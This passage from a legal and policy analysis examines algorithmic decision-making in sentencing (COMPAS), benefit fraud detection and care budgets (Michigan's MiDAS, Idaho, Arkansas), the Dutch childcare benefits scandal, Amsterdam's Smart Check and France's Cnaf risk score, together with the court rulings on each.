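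Which measure a court should prefer depends largely on what happens to people with high scores, so the formula alone cannot settle the choice. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between the groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added 24 months, then at the Broward rates Black defendants who did not reoffend would get about five more months on average than their white counterparts. If a high score led only to an offer of drug treatment, the same gap would matter much less, and a label with the same meaning for both groups might be more useful.

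No American statute or constitutional doctrine requires a sentencing tool to equalise false positives or predictive value across groups. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates in employment.

The base rates may also be wrong, because they count arrests rather than crimes. Police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other, the measured base rates are 0.30 and 0.20 even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool that predicted arrests accurately would rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, much as the health algorithm that predicted costs underrated the needs of Black patients. The Broward data cannot show how much of the difference between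 51 and 39 percent arose in this way, because they do not include crimes that police did not solve.

### Why equal protection rarely helps

A Black defendant who cited ProPublica's figures would still have a weak equal protection claim because of *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about police recruits in Washington, D.C. Applicants had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a test of verbal ability. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants, and nobody had shown that it predicted job performance. An appeals court applied the standard from *Griggs* and ruled for the rejected applicants.

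The Supreme Court reversed because equal protection requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. The department had actively recruited Black officers, and 44 percent of its recent recruits were Black, which was evidence against such a purpose. The Court left any extension of the stricter statutory test to legislatures.

Under that rule, a defendant would have to show that officials adopted or kept COMPAS at least partly to disadvantage Black people. A report like ProPublica's can prove that officials knew about the disparity, but knowing about it is not enough to show that purpose. Officials can point to accuracy studies and to the aim of keeping low-risk people out of prison.

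Statistics about actual sentences have not been enough either. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After accounting for 39 nonracial factors, the study found that people charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 because he had not proved that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. It required "exceptionally clear proof" because the criminal justice system depends on discretion. A defendant with a COMPAS score would need the same proof, and error rates from a Florida county would be little evidence of a Wisconsin judge's motives.

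The purpose requirement is less of an obstacle when a tool openly uses a protected characteristic. If COMPAS takes sex as an input, a defendant does not need statistics to prove that it classifies people by sex, and the state must justify the classification. The racial disparity in Broward County, however, could arise from criminal history and other inputs correlated with race, even if race itself is not an input. State law can go further than the Constitution. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a sentence with statistics on similar cases, without proving intent.

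### What judges do with the scores

The best evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, which uses a different tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. Their 2019 working paper reported that higher-scoring defendants received longer sentences and lower-scoring defendants received shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

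The state had explicitly told judges that the assessments were meant to reduce the prison population. But incarceration did not fall on net, and public safety did not detectably improve, according to the abstract of Stevenson's lecture in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). The researchers also found racial disparities in the scores and in how judges applied them. Judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, according to a research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The summary also describes a pretrial tool in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

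These findings weaken the Wisconsin court's case for relying on judicial discretion as the safeguard. Virginia judges did not always follow the risk scores, but they also used their discretion in ways that widened racial gaps. Even if a score is equally reliable across races, defendants are not treated equally when judges respond to it differently depending on the defendant's race.

### The law in 2026

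The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, leaving the due process question open for the rest of the country. *Loomis* still appears to be the leading decision, but it binds only Wisconsin's courts, and other states have made their own rules. Indiana's highest court had approved similar tools in 2010, as long as judges did not use them to set the overall length of a sentence. By 2016 Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment, while Idaho and Louisiana provided for one in certain cases. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) also lists Alabama, Illinois and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

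Legislatures can deal with secrecy more directly than the Wisconsin court did. A 2019 Idaho statute opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and bars their developers from claiming trade secrecy against a defendant. It covers decisions about release before trial, so it would not help a defendant like Loomis, whose score was used at sentencing.

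## Automated fraud findings and benefit cuts in Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas

Eric Loomis's due process challenge failed, but some challenges to automated benefit decisions have succeeded. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without staff review.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million, according to FOX 17 (2016). Judge Alice Batchelder set out how it worked in her dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), drawing on the trial judge's rulings. The process had five steps:

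1. A former employer objected to a claim, or MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and the wages reported for that quarter. To compare them, MiDAS spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. If a woman drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March, MiDAS treated her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she had no job.
2. MiDAS sent her a questionnaire by post or through her online account. The agency had to receive her reply within ten days.
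3. A set of fixed rules, called a logic tree, turned her answer or her silence into a finding.
4. If the finding was fraud, MiDAS sent three letters in separate envelopes. They disqualified her from benefits, ordered her to repay what she had received and added a penalty of four times that amount. Interest ran at 1 percent a month.
5. If she did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final. The agency could then intercept her tax refunds and garnish her wages.

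The word "fraud" did not appear on the questionnaire. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The result depended on the second question, about why she believed she was entitled to benefits:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| She needed the money, or someone else had filed or reported for her | Fraud |
| She had misunderstood how or when to report her earnings | Repayment, without a fraud finding |
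| "Other" | The case left the automated process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

No answer choice let a person say that she had qualified for the benefits. She could write an explanation, but MiDAS ignored it unless she had also chosen "Other". The US Department of Labor found that most of the automated fraud findings were against people who had not replied.

Many claimants probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of past claims and used whatever address it had on file, and people who had gone back to work had little reason to check an old benefits account. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable. State auditors later found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90 percent of calls to the number on its fraud letters.

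Batchelder gives the example of someone who had received $400 in benefits four years before the finding. With the penalty and with interest compounded daily, she would owe

($400 + $1,600) × (1 + 0.12/365)¹⁴⁶⁰ ≈ $3,232

Patti Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, was preparing to file for bankruptcy when she learned from her credit report that she owed $34,475.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed old cases. In the first batch of 22,427, it overturned 93 percent. That figure became famous, but the final review covered more cases and produced a lower rate. MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the breakdown:

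| Who made the finding | Cases | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

These error rates measure how often the accusation of fraud was wrong. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), officials said that most of the people cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. That qualification is fair, but the fraud finding raised a $400 debt to $2,000.

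Some of the overpayments may also have been false. Partway through its review of the cases that involved staff, the agency had cited averaged quarterly wages in 72 percent of its reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff who started from the averaged figures could repeat the computer's mistake, which may help explain why 44 percent of their cases were wrong. By early 2019, Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

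### Damages in the state courts

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested online within the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on September 9, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void". It later returned his money.

The state argued that Bauserman had sued too late, because people with such claims had to act within six months. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency took the property, not when it issued the finding. The ruling saved Bauserman's claim but excluded everyone whose money the agency had first seized before March 9, 2015.

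*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) addressed whether Michigan had to pay for the harm done by taking the money, as well as give it back. Four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people can seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority found that neither exception applied. The agency pointed to the appeals available under the unemployment statute, but the majority said those appeals dealt with benefit decisions, whereas Bauserman was challenging the use of MiDAS to take property without due process.

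Two of the three dissenters said that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, objected that the majority had replaced the test lower courts had been using without the plaintiffs asking it to. She would have applied the existing test and found no right to damages in this case. The majority has the better argument on these facts, because an appeal that ends in a refund does not compensate someone who went bankrupt in the meantime. Still, the court was assuming that the allegations were true, and no trial followed.

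The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims, or about $6,200 per claimant before legal fees. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said all of them would receive more than they had lost. But the state had falsely accused about 40,000 people, so the 2019 ruling on timing left most of them without damages.

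### Officials and contractors in the federal courts

Cahoo and others sued agency officials and three contractors in federal court in 2017. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit allowed their due process claim to proceed. It relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly* because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS had ended people's benefits without a prior hearing. The trial judge, David Lawson, then refused to certify a class, reasoning that the adequacy of the notice depended on who had received it. That left only the individual plaintiffs' claims, even though MiDAS had treated thousands of people in the same way.

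In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the last two officials in the case, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, had qualified immunity, which protects public officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits she was still receiving. Months or years before taking their money, the agency had sent each of them notices with a right to appeal, and no earlier case clearly prohibited that. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

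Batchelder would have let a jury decide. She thought the deprivation occurred when MiDAS issued its finding, so the questionnaire was the only process claimants received beforehand. Her account fits better with how the system worked, because the letters announced a finding and a penalty. Sutton himself called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said that he would have ruled the same way if staff had handled every step. Treating the seizure as the harm saved Bauserman's claim from the deadline, but in the federal case it helped the officials, who could say they had offered an appeal first.

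The contractors could not claim qualified immunity. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (E.D. Mich. 2021), Judge Lawson explained why a jury might hold two of them responsible. CSG Government Solutions managed the project and helped to write the specification, which called for software that could decide "all issue types without staff intervention". CSG also recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant had supplied usable figures. In its favour, it had advised the agency to state on the questionnaire that the inquiry was about fraud, but the agency ignored the advice.

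FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software to build MiDAS and had agreed to provide letter templates that complied with the law. The company argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson rejected this defence because Michigan law already required the agency's "representatives" to examine claims, and software is not a representative.

He also held that a contractor can be liable for a foreseeable violation even if the government makes the final decision. This test is easier for plaintiffs to meet than the one in the CoreLogic housing case, where the Second Circuit held that foreseeable harm was not enough. But the ruling only allowed the claims against the two contractors to proceed towards trial, and they were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2023.

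### Unexplained cuts in Idaho and Arkansas

In Michigan, the agency accused people of fraud. Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to decide how much care disabled people needed, and could cut a recipient's support without suspecting any wrongdoing.

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home or in the community. An assessor records what each person can do, and a formula uses the results to set the budget. When some budgets fell sharply, the state did not explain the cuts and at first called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought *K.W. v. Armstrong* in 2012, and the case became a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people.

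In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order protecting recipients from cuts, because a notice that gives only the new amount, without reasons, does not let anyone prepare an appeal. After their experts had examined the formula, the plaintiffs could also challenge its reliability. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps, then fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

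Until 2016, Arkansas let nurses decide how many hours of home care a person needed. It then began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their assessment answers and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Litigation revealed that coding errors caused the software to account improperly for diabetes and to mishandle cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people.

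Recipients won two cases over inadequate notice rather than those faults. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's highest court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the department had probably broken the rules for adopting regulations. The department's public notice had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. A trial judge struck down the rule on the same ground in 2018.

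Winmill's ruling is the most useful of these against a bad formula, because an agency can rewrite inadequate notices or redo a defective rulemaking without changing the formula. The Arkansas state ruling had one practical advantage, because it stopped the algorithm for everyone without requiring proof that any particular score was wrong.

### A trade secret and a teacher's job

Idaho had to reveal its formula, but a vendor may have a stronger claim to secrecy than a state. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned teacher scores from SAS Institute, which Cahoo had also sued. SAS estimated each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results by comparing the pupils' scores with a statistical prediction. The district used these estimates to help decide whom to dismiss, and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers rated ineffective.

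SAS would not disclose its source code or equations, and the district did not check the scores itself. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith held that a jury could find a due process violation because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had been satisfied that a defendant could check the answers fed into COMPAS, but Smith recognized that correct inputs are little help if the calculation is wrong.

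The judge reasoned that if a public employer cannot make high-stakes decisions fairly while the algorithm stays secret, the remedy is to overturn the employer's policy and leave the trade secret alone, so he did not order SAS to publish anything. This resolves the conflict because the company keeps its property and the government loses only the right to dismiss people based on a number they cannot check. It also gives public bodies a reason to demand access to the algorithm before they sign a contract.

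The teachers lost their broader claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use at all, because the Constitution requires only that their use be rationally connected to the district's goals. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

Houston's model calculated teachers' scores together, so correcting one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The district declined to do this, so a teacher who proved a mistake could still be left with the wrong score.

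### What a hearing can correct

The first of the three *Mathews* factors, the person's interest, is strong when unemployment benefits or home care are at stake. Automation mainly changes the second, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards.

A hearing officer's mistake usually affects one person, but a faulty rule in software affects everyone it applies to. Hearings can correct these errors only when people appeal. If one in ten wronged people appeals and hearings catch 90 percent of the errors they review, about 91 percent of errors go uncorrected. According to MIRS, nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 findings in Michigan's final review, so hearings corrected none of the roughly 44,000 that the agency later overturned.

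Some errors would also go undetected at a hearing. An Arkansas recipient with diabetes could have shown that she had the disease, and the hearing officer would have found it correctly recorded in her assessment, but neither could have seen that the software failed to count it.

The more valuable safeguard is a test of the system. Suppose Michigan had drawn 100 computer-only findings at random and had staff investigate each one. With a true error rate of 85 percent, the standard error of the sample's rate would be

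√(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.036

About 95 percent of such samples would show an error rate between 78 and 92 percent. Checking 100 cases at half an hour each would take 50 hours. *Mathews* leaves room for this kind of safeguard because the Supreme Court said that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in the generality of cases. Hearings are still necessary because a sample cannot show which individuals are innocent. A run of successful appeals can also alert an agency to a fault.

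The government also has legitimate interests to weigh. Fraud costs money, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) reported 162 people charged, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. The Associated Press (2017) reported that state auditors criticised the agency in January 2017 for not doing enough to collect what it was owed, while it was still reversing false accusations. Arkansas had a reasonable argument about consistency, because two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs. Moffett-Massey insisted that no federal rule prohibited automated findings, though the Labor Department told her otherwise.

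These interests justify using software to find suspicious cases, but they are weak reasons for using it to decide them. Consistency is a benefit only if the formula is right. At half an hour each, reviewing all 62,784 Michigan cases would have taken about 31,400 hours, or 16 people working for a year. The state did the reviews anyway, after it had taken the money.

### Newer disputes over benefits and health cover

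Michigan's agency was soon back in court over claims that it had demanded repayment of pandemic-era benefits before determining whether workers had filed a protest or appeal on time, or at all, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement in the case, *Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which affects more than 23,000 workers. An agency can demand repayment too early with or without an algorithm, so ending automated fraud findings could not be a complete remedy.

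Uncorrected errors are also at issue in a health insurance case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Families of patients with private Medicare plans allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care after a hospital stay. They say patients who appeal win more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

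People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure cannot be treated as the error rate for all denials. Michigan's figures do not have this weakness because its agency reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed. If the families' numbers are right, about two in every 1,000 denials are appealed, and the insurer has little financial reason to correct errors in the rest.

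Constitutional due process did not help these patients, because their insurer is a private company. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims, holding that federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the contract claims continue. The insurer's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions.

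## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and discrimination by risk model

The Dutch tax authority used a model only to choose which benefit claims its staff would check, whereas Michigan's software automatically determined that people had committed fraud. But the Dutch authority enforced the law so strictly that a small mistake could ruin a family.

The claims were for childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of registered childcare and goes to about 583,000 households. The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards, which left room for abuse. In one notorious case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and many honest parents then had to repay thousands of euros.

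By 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000.

### How the model selected claims

According to a letter to parliament from a junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021), staff built the model in 2013 from past claims they had found to be correct or incorrect. The model gave most weight to the details that best separated the two, such as a long distance between home and childcare or a small contribution by the parents.

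Every month the risk model gave each claim awaiting a decision a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

During a check, the authority withheld first payments and requested increases. New claimants could wait several months to be paid, while existing claimants kept receiving their old amount. If a caseworker found a mistake, she asked the parent for documents. When parents did not send them, or the authority failed to record them properly, staff wrongly reduced the benefit.

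The caseworkers did not see a file's risk score or the reason it was selected. Hiding the score could help keep them from deferring to it, since people tend to follow a computer's recommendation. But because they did not know why a file was selected, they could not notice when the reason was a bad one.

The model used Dutch nationality as an input and gave claimants without it a higher risk score. Officials had included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff thought foreigners made more mistakes. The model treated a person with Dutch and Moroccan nationality the same as someone with only Dutch nationality. It also used the age of a claimant's citizen service number, which is a proxy for recent immigration because most adults with new numbers have just arrived in the country.

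The nationality input lost influence over the years, and the authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The junior minister attributed the decline to the growing number of correct claims by foreigners among the model's examples, and said that better guidance, some in other languages, may have reduced their mistakes. The first examples may also have been skewed, because they came mostly from claims that staff had already chosen to review. If staff had picked foreigners' claims mainly when something looked wrong, the records would have overstated how often foreigners made mistakes. The authority later added some randomly selected claims, which would have helped to correct this.

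Among the 1,000 childcare claims with the highest scores, people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. So were single parents, city residents and families with incomes below €20,000. The junior minister attributed the pattern partly to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but did not rule out bias.

### How a check became a debt

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share was entitled to nothing. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90 percent, and a mother could prove she had paid only €900 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate correction would have been

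€9,000 − 0.90 × €9,900 = €90

The authority would have demanded the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

Staff decisions did further damage. From 2013, a special team investigating organised fraud treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the authority's approach had been disproportionately harsh. Officials also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

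Repairing the model alone would not have prevented the scandal. If the authority had kept its strict rule but chosen claims at random, it would have ruined different families, including fewer foreigners and fewer poor people. If it had kept the model but recovered only the amounts overpaid, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but parents selected unfairly would mostly have suffered delay and worry. The number of recognised victims the model selected is uncertain, partly because officials also added its scores to some of the fraud team's investigations.

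### What the investigators found

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority's report of July 2020, identifies three violations:

- The tax authority kept records of Dutch claimants' second nationalities, which it did not need.
- It used nationality as an input to the risk model, although a less intrusive method was available.
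- It used nationality to look for organised fraud, which was also unnecessary.

The regulator classed the second and third, but not the first, as discriminatory because they treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification. Press reports often conflated these findings. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), for instance, reported that more than 1.4 million people were still registered with dual nationality in May 2018 and that this registration affected their chances of getting the benefit. The risk model did not use second nationalities, though staff looked them up in fraud investigations.

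The tax authority had misled the regulator in July 2017, when it replied that it held no data on Dutch claimants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. Its benefits director conceded in April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

In 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations. In 2022 it imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for the tax authority's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines had little financial effect because the money stayed within the state.

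In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law and that ministers, parliament and the administrative courts shared the blame. The government resigned the next month. A fuller parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law, and that a similar scandal could happen again.

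### The burden of proof moves to the state

Neither the regulator nor parliament decided whether the authority had discriminated against any particular parent. Dozens of parents had complained of discrimination to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are not binding. According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the institute wanted to know whether the known violations were isolated or were signs of institutional discrimination.

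Nationality was an awkward basis for these complaints because the EU's Racial Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, therefore compared parents by origin. Its preliminary study, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), covered 2014 to 2018 and found that the authority's methods had particularly affected people of foreign origin.

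Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that these parents were eight times as likely to be seen as potential fraudsters, while NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported a 2018 ratio of five for one label. Income or family size could explain part of the gap, but a gap this wide, in a system that had openly scored nationality, is easily enough to shift the burden of proof.

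The institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, said that parents therefore need no further proof and that the tax authority must show that it did not discriminate. Nextens reported that this burden of proof applies to every complaint and that the government had wanted to avoid it. The authority can still win, for instance by showing that a specific discrepancy in the claim triggered the check. But it will often struggle to do so because its caseworkers never knew why they had been given a file, whereas missing records in the American cases mostly hurt the people suing.

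### SyRI and the choice of privacy law

A Dutch court had already stopped another fraud detection system without deciding whether it discriminated. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let public bodies combine their records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debts. Software compared the data with a secret risk model and flagged people who might be worth investigating. Agencies used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state.

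The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need", as OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* notes with some disappointment. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that need and the intrusion into private life. The state would not reveal the model or its indicators, and nobody had to tell people that the system had flagged them.

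The claimants lacked the facts to prove indirect discrimination because the state had published neither the indicators nor results by group. Under Article 8, they only had to show an interference with private life, and linking so many personal records was plainly one. The state then had to justify the interference, and its secrecy weakened its case. A court could also strike down the legislation for everybody on privacy grounds, whereas a discrimination claim might have succeeded only for one group in one neighbourhood.

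Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* mentions a substantial risk of discrimination against residents of poor neighbourhoods. The court recognised this risk but said it could not check whether the safeguards were adequate because it could not examine the model. The judgment therefore does not settle whether a government may concentrate fraud checks on poor neighbourhoods, how large a disparity it must justify, or whether a fully published model with the same effects would be lawful. A government could comply with much of the ruling by being more open and still check immigrants far more often than other people.

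### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to address both openness and discrimination in a model called Smart Check. The model was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers, who decide which ones to send to an investigator. An investigator would still decide whether anything was wrong. The city had reason to want better screening, because more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

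Braun, Geiger and Guo followed the project for *MIT Technology Review* in an article reprinted in Switzerland as *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (2025). The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, earlier benefit claims and number of past addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for the tool, lists three assessments, covering data protection, human rights and ethics.

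The city judged fairness by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups, a measure close to the one ProPublica had applied to COMPAS. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it left out nationality.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a common form of the method, the weight for each combination of group and outcome is

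(share of all cases in the group × share of all cases with the outcome) ÷ share of all cases with both

Suppose the records cover 500 Dutch and 500 non-Dutch people, and investigators found problems in 200 of the Dutch cases and 300 of the non-Dutch ones. Half of all cases then had problems.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, problem found | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Dutch, no problem | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
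| Non-Dutch, problem found | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Dutch, no problem | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

In the weighted data, problems are equally common in both groups, so inputs that merely stand in for nationality do not help the model predict them. Weighting makes sense if past investigators scrutinized foreigners more closely. If the groups' real error rates differed, weighting would make the model somewhat less accurate.

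On the old records, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate. When the city tried it on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, the model was biased again, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than non-Dutch applicants and men. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the city's data and code, found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without.

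New applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, and the pilot was fairly small, so some of the reversal could be due to chance. Reweighting by nationality also does not control errors by sex or family type, and can shift them. The city could have adjusted the model again, but it would have needed another pilot to know whether the new correction worked.

The pilot also failed in practical terms, because Smart Check flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. That alone was a good reason to stop, since every unnecessary investigation delays money that people need. The Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as the pilot's end date. Caseworkers continued to do the screening, with whatever biases they have, but the city had found the problem before it relied on the model.

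### The challenge to France's family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, the Cnaf, has used a risk score for much longer. Versions of the model that campaigners obtained raised the score for people with low incomes, people without work and some disabled people with jobs. In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the agency's refusal to stop using the score.

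The claimants allege indirect discrimination, and also direct sex discrimination because the model targets single-parent families. The indirect discrimination claim is stronger, because women head more than four-fifths of French single-parent families and the targeting therefore puts them at a particular disadvantage. The direct discrimination claim is weaker because some single parents are men, whereas the employer's reason for refusal in *Dekker* could apply only to women. If the court treats the targeting as indirect discrimination, the agency can still try to justify it.

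The Cnaf says its score helps it correct errors, limit overpayments and find people who are owed money. It also says it designed its latest model, in use since January 2026, to limit the risk of discrimination. But according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal 2025 study found that the algorithm had discriminatory effects.

The justification for targeting may depend on whether random checks would be enough. According to notes from the agency's own ethics working group, Cnaf (2025), the Council of Europe has urged states since 2017 to abandon such targeting, which would mean selecting files at random or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously. The notes predict that the agency will find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

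Suppose 5 percent of all files contain a serious error, compared with 30 percent of the highest-scoring files. To find 300 errors, the agency would need 1,000 targeted checks or 6,000 random ones. The random checks would also trouble 5,700 people whose files were in order, compared with 700 for the targeted checks. This is a serious argument for using a risk score, but it assumes that the agency has measured the error rates properly. The 700 may also include the same single mothers year after year. Checking a smaller random sample alongside the targeted files would show whether the score really finds more errors per check.

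France's official rights defender, the Défenseur des droits, has also made submissions in the case and doubts that the agency has done this work. Its *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales*, published in April 2026, criticises the excessive targeting of certain groups, loose arguments that this targeting is necessary, and poor evaluation of its effects on the people selected.

The agency published the new model's source code on January 15, 2026, after refusing to disclose the code then in use. La Quadrature du Net's February brief complained that five days after publication the agency was still defending secrecy in court without mentioning the new model. Ten more organisations have joined the case, and the coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would guide courts in every member state. The claimants expected a hearing in spring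 2026, but there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

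## Credit scores and the right to an explanation: the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases

The groups suing France's benefits agency had to campaign for the details of its scoring model. In the EU, a person refused by a lender or phone company can request some similar details about how she was scored, without having to show that anyone discriminated. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In 2023 and 2025, the Court of Justice made it much more useful against companies that sell credit scores.

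### What Article 22 restricts

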